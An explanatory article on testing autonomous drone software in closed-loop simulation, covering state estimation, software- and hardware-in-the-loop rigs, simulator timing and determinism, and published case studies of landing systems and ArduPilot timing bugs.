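# Testing autonomous drone software in simulation before flight

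## How an autonomous drone flies and why its software is tested in a closed loop

An autonomous drone is an uncrewed aircraft that flies without a person steering it. Many times a second, its onboard software works out where the aircraft is, decides where it should go next and sets the motor speeds. To test that software in simulation, engineers connect it to a computer model of the aircraft. The model supplies the readings that real sensors would give, the software sends back motor commands, and the model calculates how a real drone would move. A simulated crash damages no equipment, and testers can repeat the same scenario as often as they like. They can also create situations that nobody would create with a real aircraft, such as a frozen sensor above a crowd.

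The common type of small drone is the quadrotor, which has four fixed rotors. A rigid body can move along three axes and rotate around three. Of these six motions, Báča (2024), in *Lecture 2*, counts four that an ordinary quadrotor can control independently: its position in three dimensions and its heading. It cannot slide sideways while staying level. To go left, it has to lean left so that part of its thrust pulls it that way. Even a one-degree error in the software's estimate of tilt therefore makes a hovering quadrotor accelerate sideways at about 0.17 m/s². Ignoring drag, it drifts more than 8 metres in ten seconds unless something corrects it.

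### One cycle of the loop

A small onboard computer, the flight controller, keeps the aircraft stable. Its software is called the autopilot, and the main open-source autopilots are PX4 and ArduPilot. Each control cycle starts with the sensors, most importantly the inertial measurement unit (IMU), whose gyroscopes measure rotation rate and whose accelerometers measure acceleration. Most IMU drivers in PX4 take 1,000 samples a second, integrate them and pass on the result 250 times a second.

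The state estimator then combines the readings into one estimate of position, velocity and attitude (tilt and heading). It uses the IMU data to predict how the aircraft has moved since the last cycle, and corrects the prediction whenever a slower sensor provides a reading. A planner, which runs less often, supplies the target, such as the next waypoint or a path around a tree.

The controller compares the target with the estimate. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* show a chain of stages in which the output of one is the target of the next. Suppose the drone hovers 2 metres east of where it should be. The position stage multiplies that error by a gain to produce a target velocity, perhaps 2 m/s to the west. The velocity stage converts the difference between target and estimated velocity into a desired acceleration, which a conversion step translates into a total thrust and a westward tilt. The attitude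 stage converts the tilt error into a target rotation rate, and the rate stage compares that with the gyroscope readings to calculate the torque needed. The velocity and rate stages are PID controllers, which add three terms based on the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. Finally, the mixer translates the thrust and torque into a command for each motor, speeding up the eastern motors and slowing down the western ones.

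The drone tilts west and starts to move. Four milliseconds later, the IMU delivers new data, and the software's own commands have partly caused the motion it measures.

### What the sensors measure, and which computer uses them

The software can calculate the drone's attitude and position from the IMU alone, by integrating the rotation rate once and the acceleration twice. But small errors accumulate in the integration, and ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning* states that the velocity and position errors grow too large after a few seconds. The other sensors are used to correct this drift. The accelerometers also help, because they sense gravity, which OpenIMU, an open platform for inertial units, uses as a reference to correct the attitude obtained from the gyroscopes.

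Satellite positioning, such as GPS, gives absolute position and velocity. A standard receiver has a horizontal error of roughly 0.8 metres. Before using the data, PX4 by default requires an estimated error below 3 metres and at least six satellites, among other checks, over ten seconds. The barometer gives height from air pressure, so a change in the weather or the sensor's temperature looks like a climb or a descent. The magnetometer gives heading, though strong currents near the sensor can spoil it. A rangefinder measures the distance to whatever is below, which differs from altitude when the ground slopes. PX4's *Computer Vision* lists camera-based methods including optical flow, which calculates horizontal velocity from the movement of the ground in the image (with a rangefinder to supply the scale), and visual-inertial odometry, which combines camera and IMU data to track position and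 attitude where satellite signals are missing or poor. Cameras can also detect obstacles.

Not every drone has all of these sensors. PX4's *Sensor Hardware & Setup* lists a gyroscope, accelerometer, magnetometer and barometer as the minimum, plus satellite or other positioning for any automatic flight mode.

Image processing needs more computing power than most flight controllers have, so many autonomous drones carry a companion computer, a second, more powerful machine that usually runs Linux. In the typical PX4 arrangement, the flight controller runs the sensor drivers, the state estimator and the controllers, while the companion computer handles vision and the tasks that depend on it. A fast serial or network link connects the two. ArduPilot's *Companion Computers* describes the same division, in which the companion receives the autopilot's data, including the satellite position, and can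 send back commands that alter the flight. A tester therefore has to consider both computers and the link between them, which can slow down or fail.

### How the estimator corrects itself, and when it refuses to

Most state estimators are Kalman filters. A Kalman filter carries, along with each estimate, a figure for how uncertain that estimate is, and uses it to decide how much weight a new reading deserves. In one dimension the arithmetic is short. Let *x* be the predicted height and *P* its variance (the square of its standard deviation), and let *z* be the barometer's reading with variance *R*. Then:

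- the innovation, the difference between reading and prediction, is *ν = z − x*;
- the gain is *K = P / (P + R)*;
- the corrected height is *x + Kν*, and its variance is *(1 − K)P*.

For example, suppose the predicted height is 10.0 m with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, so *P* = 0.25, and the barometer reads 10.8 m with a standard deviation of 1.0 m, so *R* = 1. The innovation is 0.8 m and the gain is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, so the estimate rises by 0.16 m to 10.16 m. It moves only a fifth of the way toward the barometer reading because the prediction has the smaller standard deviation. The standard deviation of the estimate shrinks from 0.50 to about 0.45 m.

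Suppose the barometer now reads 14.0 m, which differs from the prediction by 4.0 m. If the assumed variances are right, these differences, called innovations, should have a standard deviation of √(*P + R*), here 1.12 m, so this one is 3.6 standard deviations. Autopilots compare this number with a limit called the innovation gate. With the gate set to 3, ArduPilot discards any reading more than three standard deviations from the prediction, so the filter ignores this one and keeps its prediction. Tightening the gate rejects more bad readings but also more good ones.

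The gate can still let bad readings through. While the filter accepts no readings, its uncertainty grows and the gate widens. Once *P* has reached 1.0, the same 4.0 m innovation is only 2.8 standard deviations, so the filter accepts it with a gain of 0.5 and the estimated height jumps by 2 metres. A small constant error is in one way worse, because it passes the gate every time. If a barometer reads 0.8 m too high and no other sensor measures height, the estimate gradually moves to the wrong value while the innovations shrink, making the filter appear more accurate.

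The filter in a real autopilot does the same with matrices. PX4's has 24 state variables, among them the wind and the biases of the gyroscopes, and because the filter tracks how errors in different variables go together, a satellite position can correct the tilt and the gyroscope bias as well. Three features of PX4's version matter for testing:

- The IMU data serve only for prediction, so they never face an innovation gate. Strong vibration can corrupt the predicted height so badly that the filter rejects the barometer, which was right.
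- Rejection does not last for ever. If a rangefinder is the active source of height and disagrees for five seconds, the filter resets its height to match the rangefinder. If another source of height is available, it declares the rangefinder faulty.
- Readings arrive with different delays, and the filter runs slightly in the past so that it can compare each one with the prediction for the right moment. Somebody has to set those delays. At 10 m/s, an error of 0.1 seconds in the setting produces an innovation of a metre from a perfect sensor.

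### Why unit tests and fixed inputs are not enough

A unit test calls one piece of code with a chosen input and checks the output. For example, a test of a height controller might input a height 1 metre below the target and check that the controller commands more thrust. Unit tests take little effort and catch real mistakes, but they don't check how the drone would respond to the output.

A toy example shows what the unit test misses. Suppose each command removes a fraction *k* of a drone's measured height error. With *k* = 0.5, an error of 1 metre shrinks to 0.5, then 0.25, and dies away. With *k* = 2.2, it goes to −1.2, 1.44, then −1.73, and the drone swings up and down by growing amounts until it crashes. Both controllers pass the unit test, since both command more thrust when the drone is low. Delay can also cause oscillation. With *k* = 1, the controller removes the whole error in one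 step, but if each reading arrives one step late, the same controller produces errors of 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 and so on without end.

Even a long list of prepared sensor readings cannot show whether the aircraft settles, because the readings do not respond to the software's outputs. If the list puts the drone 1 metre too low, the error remains however much thrust the software commands. Even a sound PID controller will look broken, because its accumulated-error term keeps growing while the error persists. Testing whether the aircraft settles requires a closed loop, in which the software's outputs change its later inputs.

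Mandrioli, Nyberg Carlsson and Maggio (2023) point out in *Testing Abstractions for Cyber-Physical Control Systems* that a malfunction in one component of a closed loop spreads to all the others, which makes its origin hard to find. They demonstrate this with a simulated electric motor that has to turn its shaft to a given angle. In one run they altered a matrix multiplication in the state estimator, as a programmer might by mistake. In another they ran the correct code every 0.06 seconds instead of every 0.05, as if an engineer had configured the hardware wrongly. Both runs produced similar oscillations after each change of target, so the plots alone were not enough to identify the cause. Testing the real code without the real hardware would identify it, because the oscillation would persist only if the code were at fault.

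### Real parts and modelled parts

For this reason, the standard test setups all close the loop but differ in which parts are real. The plant model is the set of equations that represent the aircraft, its motors and the surrounding air. The table follows the scheme of Mandrioli and colleagues, who call the last row "real-physics-in-the-loop".

| Setup | Control software | Computer | Aircraft and air | What must hold for the result to count |
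|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | modelled | modelled | modelled | The plant model is accurate, and the finished code does what the control model does |
| Software-in-the-loop (SIL) | real | modelled, or an ordinary computer | modelled | The plant model is accurate, and the substitute computer matches the real one where it matters, for instance in timing |
| Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) | real | real | modelled | The plant model is accurate, and feeding in simulated signals does not disturb the computer's inputs and outputs |
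| Flight test | real | real | real | No modelling assumption |

A flight test covers only the situations that someone chose to fly. In *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline*, Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2025) give the usual order of testing as software-in-the-loop (SIL), hardware-in-the-loop (HIL), flight in a controlled space and flight in the field. They add that many commercial developers skip the simulated stages because they lack time or equipment.

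### Bugs, sensor faults, failures and what counts as a pass

Test results become hard to interpret when people use "fault" and "failure" loosely. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, sets out the standard chain from fault to error to failure. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure occurs when the service the system delivers departs from correct service. On a drone, it helps to separate two kinds of fault. A bug is a defect in the software. A sensor fault occurs when a sensor's output differs, in value or timing, from what a healthy sensor would report.

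A software bug and a sensor fault often cause a failure only in combination. Suppose the code keeps using the last rangefinder reading after the rangefinder stops sending data. That bug can lie dormant through months of good flights. Then the rangefinder drops out during a descent (a sensor fault), the bug becomes active, the estimated height is wrong (an error), and the drone flies into the ground (a failure). If the barometer had corrected the estimate in time, the error would not have led to a failure, and Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never do. They also hold that an external fault does harm only where an internal weakness lets it. Testers cause sensor faults on purpose to find those weaknesses.

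An autopilot's last line of defence is the failsafe, an automatic response to a detected problem. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* lists these responses in order of increasing severity: a warning, holding position, returning home, landing, stopping the motors, and flight termination, which shuts off the controllers and may release a parachute. If several failsafes trigger at once, PX4 takes the most severe action. When an autonomous multirotor loses its position estimate, PX4 tries to return home, lands on the spot if it lacks the global position needed to return, and simply descends if it has no position estimate at all. A failsafe responds only to problems the software detects, so the barometer that reads 0.8 metres high will not trigger one.

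This affects the pass criterion, the rule for judging whether a run succeeded. Control engineers usually start from a step change in the target. In Mandrioli and colleagues' motor example, the target moves from 50° to 70°, and the shaft must stay within 2° of it from the tenth second on. A drone might similarly have to climb from 10 to 12 metres and be within 0.2 metres of the new height after five seconds. The tester should check this against the true height in the simulator, because a drone with a biased barometer can be at the wrong height while its own estimate is exactly on target. Failsafes make the criterion harder to choose. If a drone loses its satellite signal and lands safely 300 metres short of its destination, the run passes under a rule of "no crash" but fails under a rule of "reach the last waypoint", so the tester has to choose the rule before the run starts.

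## Software-in-the-loop: running the flight code against a simulated aircraft

A software-in-the-loop (SIL) test consists of one short exchange between the autopilot and the plant model, repeated hundreds of times per simulated second.

### One simulation step

PX4's *Gazebo Classic Simulation* sets out the exchange for Gazebo Classic, the older version of the open-source robot simulator Gazebo:

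1. The simulator sends a set of sensor readings with a timestamp, and PX4 sets its clock by the timestamp.
2. PX4 runs one cycle of state estimation and control and returns the motor commands.
3. The simulator, which has waited for those commands, calculates the forces on the aircraft, moves it forward by one time step and works out the next sensor readings.

PX4 cannot send motor commands while it is starting up, so the simulator sends sensor readings without waiting for a reply until the first command arrives. ArduPilot's simulation follows much the same cycle, normally using a physics model built into its own program.

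Many simulators exchange data with the flight code using MAVLink, the message format drones also use to communicate with ground stations. PX4's *Simulation* lists messages for the IMU, satellite positioning and optical flow, plus one with the simulated aircraft's true position, attitude and speed. Testers can log these true values and compare them with PX4's estimates.

### The equations of the plant model

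The plant model does its work in step 3. It treats the drone as a rigid body, with one equation for its movement and one for its rotation:

- *m · dv/dt = A · T + m · g + F*
- *J · dω/dt = τ − ω × (J · ω)*

In the first equation, *m* is the mass, *v* the velocity, *T* the total thrust, *g* gravity and *F* the air drag. Thrust always points out of the top of the drone, and the matrix *A*, which encodes the attitude, converts it to a direction in space. In the second equation, *ω* is the rotation rate, *J* the moment of inertia (the resistance to a change in rotation) and *τ* the torque. The term *ω × (J · ω)* links rotations about different axes and matters mainly in fast manoeuvres. Integrating *v* gives the position, and integrating *ω* gives the attitude.

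Each rotor's thrust *f* is proportional to the square of its speed *Ω*, so *f = c · Ω²*. *ROSflight 2.0* (Moore, Tokumaru and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open-source autopilot for research, gives the constant as *c = C · ρ · D⁴ / 4π²*, where *C* is a coefficient of the propeller, *ρ* the air density and *D* the propeller's diameter. In air that is 10% thinner, the rotors have to spin about 5% faster to produce the same thrust. Each rotor also produces torque, because its thrust acts at a distance from the centre of mass and tips the drone, and the drag on its blades twists the airframe against the direction of spin.

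PX4's simulated Iris quadrotor has a mass of 1.535 kg and a thrust constant of 5.84 × 10⁻⁶, with rotor speed in radians per second. To hover, it needs:

- a total thrust of 1.535 × 9.81 = 15.06 N, or 3.76 N per rotor;
- a rotor speed of √(3.76 / 5.84 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 803 rad/s.

Suppose PX4 now raises all four rotors by 5%, to 843 rad/s, and the simulator advances by 4 milliseconds:

- the total thrust becomes 16.60 N, which exceeds the weight by 1.54 N;
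- the upward acceleration is 1.54 / 1.535 ≈ 1.01 m/s²;
- the upward velocity after the step is 1.01 × 0.004 ≈ 0.004 m/s;
- the height has not changed yet, because the simplest integration method, forward Euler, moves the aircraft with the velocity it had at the start of the step.

PX4's built-in simulator, SIH, uses forward Euler. The error is small here. After 250 steps, or one second, the simulated drone has climbed 0.501 m, while the exact answer is 0.503 m. The simulated accelerometer measures every force except gravity, and its reading rises from 9.81 to 10.82 m/s². The simulator can add noise to the reading before sending it.

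Rotation is more sensitive to rotor speed. A drone of this size might have rotors 0.2 m from its centre line and a moment of inertia of 0.03 kg·m². If the two rotors on one side speed up by 1% and the other two slow down by 1%, the drone starts to roll with an acceleration of about 2 rad/s² (115°/s²).

Real motors take time to change speed. The Iris settings in *Increase Iris Power*, a post on PX4's forum, include a time constant of 0.0125 seconds for speeding up and 0.025 seconds for slowing down. With that lag, the rotors complete only 27% of the change in the first 4 milliseconds, and the acceleration reaches 0.27 m/s² instead of the 1.01 m/s² it would reach without the lag. A plant model that left out the lag would make the drone look easier to control than it is.

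Wrong parameters cause larger errors than the integration method. *How to calculate Total Thrust of iris model* (2024), a blog post, first treats the model's maximum rotor speed of 1,100 as revolutions per minute. The four rotors then produce 0.31 N, about a fiftieth of the weight, and the post marks this calculation as wrong. In radians per second, the same figure gives 28.3 N, nearly twice the weight. Copying settings between models is also risky. The x500, a newer quadrotor model, has a thrust constant of 8.55 × 10⁻⁶ according to *Different parameters between gz model and PX4 Airframe*, a forum post. An Iris with that constant would get 46% more thrust from the same rotor speed. The autopilot's mixer uses its own description of the aircraft, separate from the simulator's, so PX4's *SIH Simulation* tells testers to check that both descriptions fit the same vehicle.

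### Lockstep and simulated time

In lockstep mode, the simulator and PX4 wait for each other at every step, so simulated time doesn't have to match real time. If the computer needs 20 milliseconds to calculate a 4-millisecond step, PX4's clock still advances by 4 milliseconds. Testers can pause a flight to go through the code line by line, or run it as fast as the computer allows. According to PX4, simulations with the current version of Gazebo run at about 6 to 10 times real time on a powerful desktop and 3 to 4 times on a notebook. At 8 times real time, 300 ten-minute missions take a little over six hours instead of fifty. With ArduPilot, the tester may have to change the speed in two places. *Multi-vehicle faster-than-real-time SITL with Gazebo Harmonic*, a forum post, combines ArduPilot's speed-up option with a setting in Gazebo.

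Without lockstep, both programs follow the computer's ordinary clock, so a slow computer can cause errors that look like a sensor failure. In *Sending actuator_control commands externally. But also need lockstep enabled*, a PX4 forum user describes disabling lockstep on a weak laptop. PX4 then reported that the accelerometer and gyroscope had timed out, and the simulated drone became very unstable. This is a false alarm, meaning that the simulated test fails although the real drone would fly well. Project AirSim's *PX4 Lockstep Mode* avoids such false alarms by advancing the clock with each sensor update sent to PX4, so a slow computer only makes the test take longer.

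Lockstep can also cause the opposite mistake, a false pass, in which the simulated test succeeds but the real drone would fail. Simulated time stops while PX4 calculates, so a control cycle that would take 10 milliseconds on the real flight controller appears to take no time. On the real drone, that cycle would be far too slow for a loop that runs every 4 milliseconds.

Programs for the companion computer, many of which exchange messages through ROS (Robot Operating System), often do not run in lockstep. A program runs in lockstep only if it reads the simulated clock and the simulator waits for its output. Suppose a path planner needs 50 milliseconds to find a way around a tree. At 5 m/s, the drone flies 0.25 metres in that time. If the tester speeds the simulation up tenfold and the planner is not in lockstep, the drone flies 2.5 metres before it gets the new path, and may hit a tree that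 it would have avoided in reality.

### Why the same test can give different results

Simulators generate noise and gusts from pseudo-random numbers, and a starting number called the seed determines the whole sequence. If a simulated flight crashes, a developer can rerun it with the same seed to reproduce the same noise and gusts, which helps in finding the cause. Repeating a successful flight with many different seeds shows whether it succeeded by luck.

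But the same seed doesn't guarantee the same flight. When several programs run side by side, the operating system may run them in a different order each time, so a camera image may reach the planner one step earlier in one run than in the next. Rounding errors can also vary between runs. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit, and a physics engine that spreads its sums over several processor cores may add the numbers in a different order each time. Near an obstacle, a tiny difference can determine whether the drone turns left or right. The flight software may also use random numbers. *Towards Robust Autonomous Landing Systems* (Schroder, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses a path planner called RRT\*, which searches for a route by trying random points in space, so repeating a flight requires fixing the planner's seed too.

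SIH has fewer of these problems because its physics runs inside the PX4 process, and no message between programs can arrive late. The PX4 project describes SIH's results as deterministic, which applies to the autopilot and the physics but not to an external planner.

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Schroder and colleagues ran each of their scenarios three times and averaged the results, which reduces the effect of chance but can easily miss a rare crash. If a scenario ends in a crash in 10% of runs, three runs will all succeed 73% of the time. The tester needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash.

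### A desktop build or an emulated chip

For a SIL test, developers usually compile the flight code for a desktop's processor and operating system, so the program they test is not the same one that flies. The estimator, controllers and failsafe logic stay the same, but the sensor drivers aren't used because the readings arrive as messages. The desktop's operating system also decides when each task runs. PX4 even uses different files to receive the simulated data in the desktop build and on a real flight controller.

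Integer types can also differ in size between the flight controller and the computer running the simulation. Suppose a programmer stores the time since start-up, in microseconds, in the C type "unsigned long". On a 32-bit flight controller, that variable returns to zero after 71.6 minutes. On a 64-bit Linux desktop, the same type has twice as many bits and takes more than half a million years to do so, so no desktop test will run long enough to expose the problem.

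An emulator such as QEMU or Renode can run the unmodified flight program by imitating the chip instruction by instruction, so the timer would overflow as it does in the air. The drivers run too, if someone has written a model of each sensor's electronic interface. Emulators generally do not reproduce exact timing, including how long the real chip takes for each instruction and how its parts compete for memory. Neither method reproduces faults such as a loose connector or a dip in the supply voltage.

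Moore and colleagues say ROSflight runs the same code in simulation and in flight. This is true of the core firmware, but in simulation a simulated board replaces the layer that operates the hardware. A simulation on one desktop also has no cable between the companion computer and the flight controller, so testers have to add the communication delay themselves. Moore and colleagues measured this delay on real hardware by sending the flight controller 400 commands a second for 45 seconds and timing each round trip. With a Raspberry Pi 5 and a separate flight controller, the average was 1.7 milliseconds but the longest was 84, enough time for more than thirty further commands. On a board that combines both computers, the average was 0.4 milliseconds and the longest was 2.3.

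### The simulators in use in 2026

The choice of simulator depends mostly on whether the software being tested needs images. The Chinese edition of PX4's simulation guide, *仿真*, recommends Gazebo for cameras, laser scanners and custom surroundings, and SIH for fast tests of the controllers. The guide advises against Gazebo Classic for new projects because PX4's core team is ending maintenance of it.

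AirSim, a Microsoft Research simulator built on the Unreal game engine, appears in much of the published research, and Project AirSim is one of its successors. PteroSim is a newer tool that is also built on Unreal, and *Simulating UAVs In Unreal Engine* (Skyforest, 2026) reports that it runs PX4, ArduPilot and Betaflight, an autopilot popular with hobbyists. Other developers have connected PX4 to Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robot simulator.

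| Simulator | What calculates the motion | Sensors and images |
|---|---|---|
| Gazebo | A separate physics engine, for multirotors, planes and rovers | IMU, satellite positioning, barometer, magnetometer, cameras, laser scanners |
| SIH | Equations inside PX4; only the quadrotor model counts as stable | The same basic sensors plus airspeed, distance and optical flow; no rendered images |
| Project AirSim | Its own simulated aircraft, in lockstep with PX4 | Sensor data for PX4, and rendered images |
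| Isaac Sim-based tools | Nvidia's PhysX engine, with rotor forces supplied by the tool | Basic sensors from the tool, images from Isaac Sim |
| ROSflight 2.0 | Exchangeable modules for forces and motion, or Gazebo | Basic sensors plus sonar and air pressure for airspeed; images through the HoloOcean simulator |
| PteroSim | JSBSim, a flight dynamics program | Simulated sensors, with scenes drawn in Unreal |

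Better graphics do not make the simulated flight more realistic. A photorealistic scene may help to test a marker detector even if the simulated aircraft has the wrong motor lag. In *Holybro x500*, a thread on PX4's forum, one user warns that the default aircraft models "are not super close to reality". This is only one person's judgement, but it is a good reason to measure the real drone's mass, thrust and motor response before trusting the simulated one. Other simplifications are deliberate. In SIH, satellite positions arrive without delay and PX4 sets the estimator's delay to zero to match, so tests in SIH cannot reveal a wrong delay setting.

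### Running the tests at each code change

SIL testing needs neither a drone nor a pilot, so a server can run it each time a developer submits a change. The server compiles the new code, starts the simulator without graphics and flies a set of scripted missions. For each mission, it compares the aircraft's true path with the pass criterion and stores the log. If a mission fails, the developer has to explain or fix the failure before the change goes into the main version.

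Regression tests fly simulated missions to check that a change has not broken something that worked before. PX4 has tests that use MAVSDK, a library for commanding a drone from a program. *Setting Speed Factor for PX4 SITL*, a forum thread, notes that these tests can run faster than real time. ArduPilot's equivalent is called autotest. Developers can add missions as they learn of new failures. For example, if a rangefinder's reading once froze and led the drone into the ground, they can make that descent a permanent test.

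Flaky tests are a serious problem. If each of 200 missions fails at random 1% of the time, all 200 succeed in only 13% of runs. Developers may then get used to rerunning failed missions until they pass, and so miss a real bug that occurs once in a hundred flights. It is safer to run the failed mission many times with both the old and the new code and compare the failure rates.

### A landing system in the staged pipeline

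Jiang and colleagues take one system through four stages of testing, starting with SIL. Their drone flies to satellite-navigation coordinates, searches for a printed square marker with a downward-facing camera, hovers to confirm it has the right marker, and lands on it. Schroder and colleagues, from the same research group, report the detailed results.

The SIL tests used ten AirSim maps of rural, suburban and urban areas, with ten scenarios per map, half of them in bad weather. The tests also included false markers near the real one. PX4, the landing software and the simulator all ran on one desktop computer. The paper gives the number of scenarios as 100 in one place and 150 in another.

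| Version | Marker detection and path planning | Successful landings | Collisions | Poor landings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conventional image processing; no obstacle avoidance | 24.67% | 71.33% | 4.00% |
| 2 | Neural network; planner that considers nearby obstacles | 42.00% | 48.67% | 9.34% |
| 3 | Neural network; map of all obstacles seen so far, with RRT\* | 84.00% | 3.33% | 12.67% |

Fewer collisions account for the whole improvement. Jiang and colleagues blame the first version's failures partly on frequent loss of the marker, but in Schroder and colleagues' figures that version's detector missed the marker in only 4% of cases, compared with 2% for the third version. The rise in poor landings is less worrying than it looks, because more drones got far enough to land. Among flights without a collision, the share of poor landings was 14%, 18% and 13% for the three versions.

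The simulated crashes showed the team what to change. The second version added a safety margin around each obstacle, but close to a building this margin could include the drone's own position. The software then either treated every path as unsafe or fell back on a straight line through the obstacle. The third version mostly avoided this, but sometimes planned corners too sharp for the drone to follow. Jiang and colleagues note that the simulator, AirSim, represented moving pedestrians and vehicles poorly.

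Schroder and colleagues then moved the third version's landing software to a Jetson Nano, a small companion computer, while the aircraft and PX4 remained simulated. Successful landings fell from 84% to 72% and collisions rose from 3% to 14%, mainly because the Jetson Nano did not finish computing new paths in time.

Jiang and colleagues next flew the drone indoors, in a warehouse, on a safety line. They report landings within 5 cm of the marker's centre, but the drone recovered badly when the marker briefly disappeared from view, so they added a routine that makes it hover and search. They also used recordings from the warehouse for regression tests in the first stage. Outdoors, gusts during the final descent increased the average error to about 15 cm, and the team retuned the controller. Schroder and colleagues report a larger average error in their real flights, 60 cm against 25 cm in simulation,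 and attribute the difference mainly to satellite positioning errors and wind.

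## Hardware-in-the-loop: running the same code on the real flight computer

In a hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) test, the autopilot runs on the flight controller that will later fly, while a plant model, usually on a separate computer, still simulates the aircraft and the air. The flight controller sits on a desk, so its own sensors would measure no motion. The tester therefore has to replace their readings with simulated ones or stimulate the sensors artificially, and this choice largely determines which bugs the test can find.

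"Hardware-in-the-loop" (HIL) means different things in different fields. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) call a test "processor-in-the-loop" if only the flight processor is real, and HIL if it also includes real sensors and actuators. By that definition, most drone tests described as HIL are processor-in-the-loop tests.

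### What changes on the real processor

A desktop computer has several fast cores and gigabytes of memory. The original Pixhawk, a widely used flight controller, has 256 kilobytes of working memory and one 168 MHz core, which all its tasks share. When a sensor has a new reading or a byte arrives on a serial port, the hardware triggers an interrupt, which makes the processor suspend its current task and run a short piece of code. A scheduler determines which task runs next. Sensors often share a bus (a set of wires for data), so a slow transfer from one can hold up another.

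Tasks on the flight computer start late, by varying amounts. *Scheduling Analysis of UAV Flight Control Workloads on PREEMPT_RT Linux* (2026) states that in a loop running 250 times a second, a scheduling delay of more than half a millisecond can destabilise the drone.

Limited memory on a flight computer can force developers to leave out parts of the autopilot. To save space on a small board called the ARK FPV, PX4 version 1.18 restricts the board's default firmware to multicopters, so a fixed-wing aircraft running that firmware has no fixed-wing controller. A SIL test of the same aircraft would still pass, because the desktop build has no such space limit.

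The real processor also has a clock that keeps running while the simulator calculates. Suppose each 4-millisecond step takes the simulator 5 milliseconds, and the simulated drone is rolling at 100°/s. In each step the drone turns by 0.4°, but the flight controller integrates the gyroscope reading over 5 milliseconds and gets 0.5°. After one second on the processor's clock, its attitude estimate is 20° wrong, unless other sensors correct it. For the same reason, a HIL test cannot run faster than real time the way many SIL tests do.

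### Missed deadlines in ArduPilot

In *Model-based Real-time Testing of Drone Autopilots*, Patelli and Mottola looked for timing bugs in ArduPilot 3.1.0 on a Pixhawk. The control loop ran 400 times a second, which left 2.5 milliseconds for each pass. The critical part, called the fast loop, read the sensors and controlled the motors. Less urgent tasks, such as logging, shared the remaining time.

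They first measured how long each step of the fast loop took. They altered the code to signal each step on one of the board's pins, and a Raspberry Pi on the drone recorded the signals during more than 30 hours of flight. One step, which only set three integer variables, was usually very quick but occasionally took thousands of clock cycles because interrupts had suspended it. Ten thousand cycles last only 0.06 milliseconds on this processor, but many such delays can occur in the same pass of the loop.

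Patelli and Mottola then built a model of the paths through the fast loop and gave it to Uppaal, a program that searches all possible executions of a model for one that breaks a given rule. With average execution times, or with the slowest 1% of measurements left out, ArduPilot kept every rule. With the full range of measured times, it broke three:

- The fast loop could take longer than 2.5 milliseconds.
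- The failsafe could start too late. The limit was 0.5 seconds after the loss of the remote control and 2 seconds after the loss of the telemetry radio.
- A failsafe that started late might never switch off, even after the signal returned.

A model can predict executions that never happen in practice, so the researchers flew for another ten hours, disconnecting the telemetry radio for ten seconds every two minutes. In roughly 300 disconnections, they observed six of the predicted violations, two overlong passes and four late failsafes. The true number may be higher, because the monitoring could recognise only the event sequences that Uppaal had found. ArduPilot's developers confirmed the bugs, and some thought a proper fix would require a significant redesign.

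The study dates from 2016, and its failure rate does not apply to current versions. But the cause, interrupts that pile up at a bad moment, can affect any autopilot on a small processor. An ordinary SIL test cannot find such a bug, because the desktop has different interrupts and far more computing power. A HIL test can find it only if the test rig produces the same interrupts as real sensors.

### Where the simulated readings enter

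The simplest rigs send finished sensor readings to the autopilot as messages. In PX4's HIL mode, a simulator on a desktop computer sends MAVLink messages over USB or a serial cable, and PX4 does not start its real sensor drivers. *RflyUT-Sim* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) also connects the flight controller by USB, and lets it fly through simulated city traffic among purely virtual drones. Such a test runs the estimator, controllers and failsafe logic on the real processor, but bypasses the sensor drivers, sensor buses and their interrupts. The incoming messages also cause interrupts, but in a different pattern, so the test could easily miss the delays that Patelli and Mottola found.

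PX4's documentation is inconsistent about whether SIL or HIL tests run more of the flight code. *Hardware in the Loop Simulation (HITL)* states that SIL runs more of the standard code, because some core modules skip part of their normal work in HIL mode. *Hardware Simulation* states that simulation on the real board runs more of the flight code. The two pages may be referring to different code, since SIL runs more of the modules' normal logic, while HIL runs the board's own operating system and scheduler. A team that wants to cover both needs both tests.

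Dai, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Unified Simulation and Test Platform for Control Systems of Unmanned Vehicles*, supply the readings as electrical signals instead. They disconnected the sensors of a Pixhawk and wired the sensor pins to an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits, which imitated the missing sensors. On an SPI bus, which many IMUs use, the processor sends a command and reads the reply in the bytes that follow immediately. At a bus speed of 10 MHz, a byte lasts 0.8 microseconds, and the FPGA must recognise the command and prepare the reply in the gap between two bytes. Dai and colleagues estimate that this requires about 100 million updates a second, while the processor of an ordinary simulation computer usually manages fewer than 100,000. They therefore used a conventional processor to calculate the aircraft's motion, up to 5,000 times a second, and the FPGA to handle the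 communication.

This method includes the real drivers, buses and interrupts in the test. The tester has to know which sensor chips the board uses but does not need the source code, so the method also works on closed commercial products. Dai and colleagues compared the rig with a real 1.4 kg quadrotor and found similar vibration in the IMU readings and a similar pitch response.

*A Chip-Level Testing Platform of Unmanned Vehicle Autopilot Systems* (2024) describes a later rig of the same kind and reports that it worked with three flight controllers after changes to their settings but not their code. The rig imitates one IMU, one magnetometer, one barometer and one satellite receiver, including the identification codes that the drivers check at start-up. In one test, the rig simulated a broken wire to the accelerometer and the drone crashed at once. The paper concludes that the tested system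 had no redundant hardware. But the board, a Pixhawk 4, has two IMUs and the rig imitated only one, so the crash may have been a false alarm.

Testers can also leave the sensors in place and stimulate them physically. A signal generator can feed imitation satellite signals into the receiver's antenna socket, a screen can show rendered scenes to a camera, and a motorised table can rotate the IMU. This tests the sensors themselves, including the receiver's internal software and the camera's automatic exposure. However, the equipment adds errors. A screen cannot match the brightness of sunlight, and everything on it is at the same distance from the lens.

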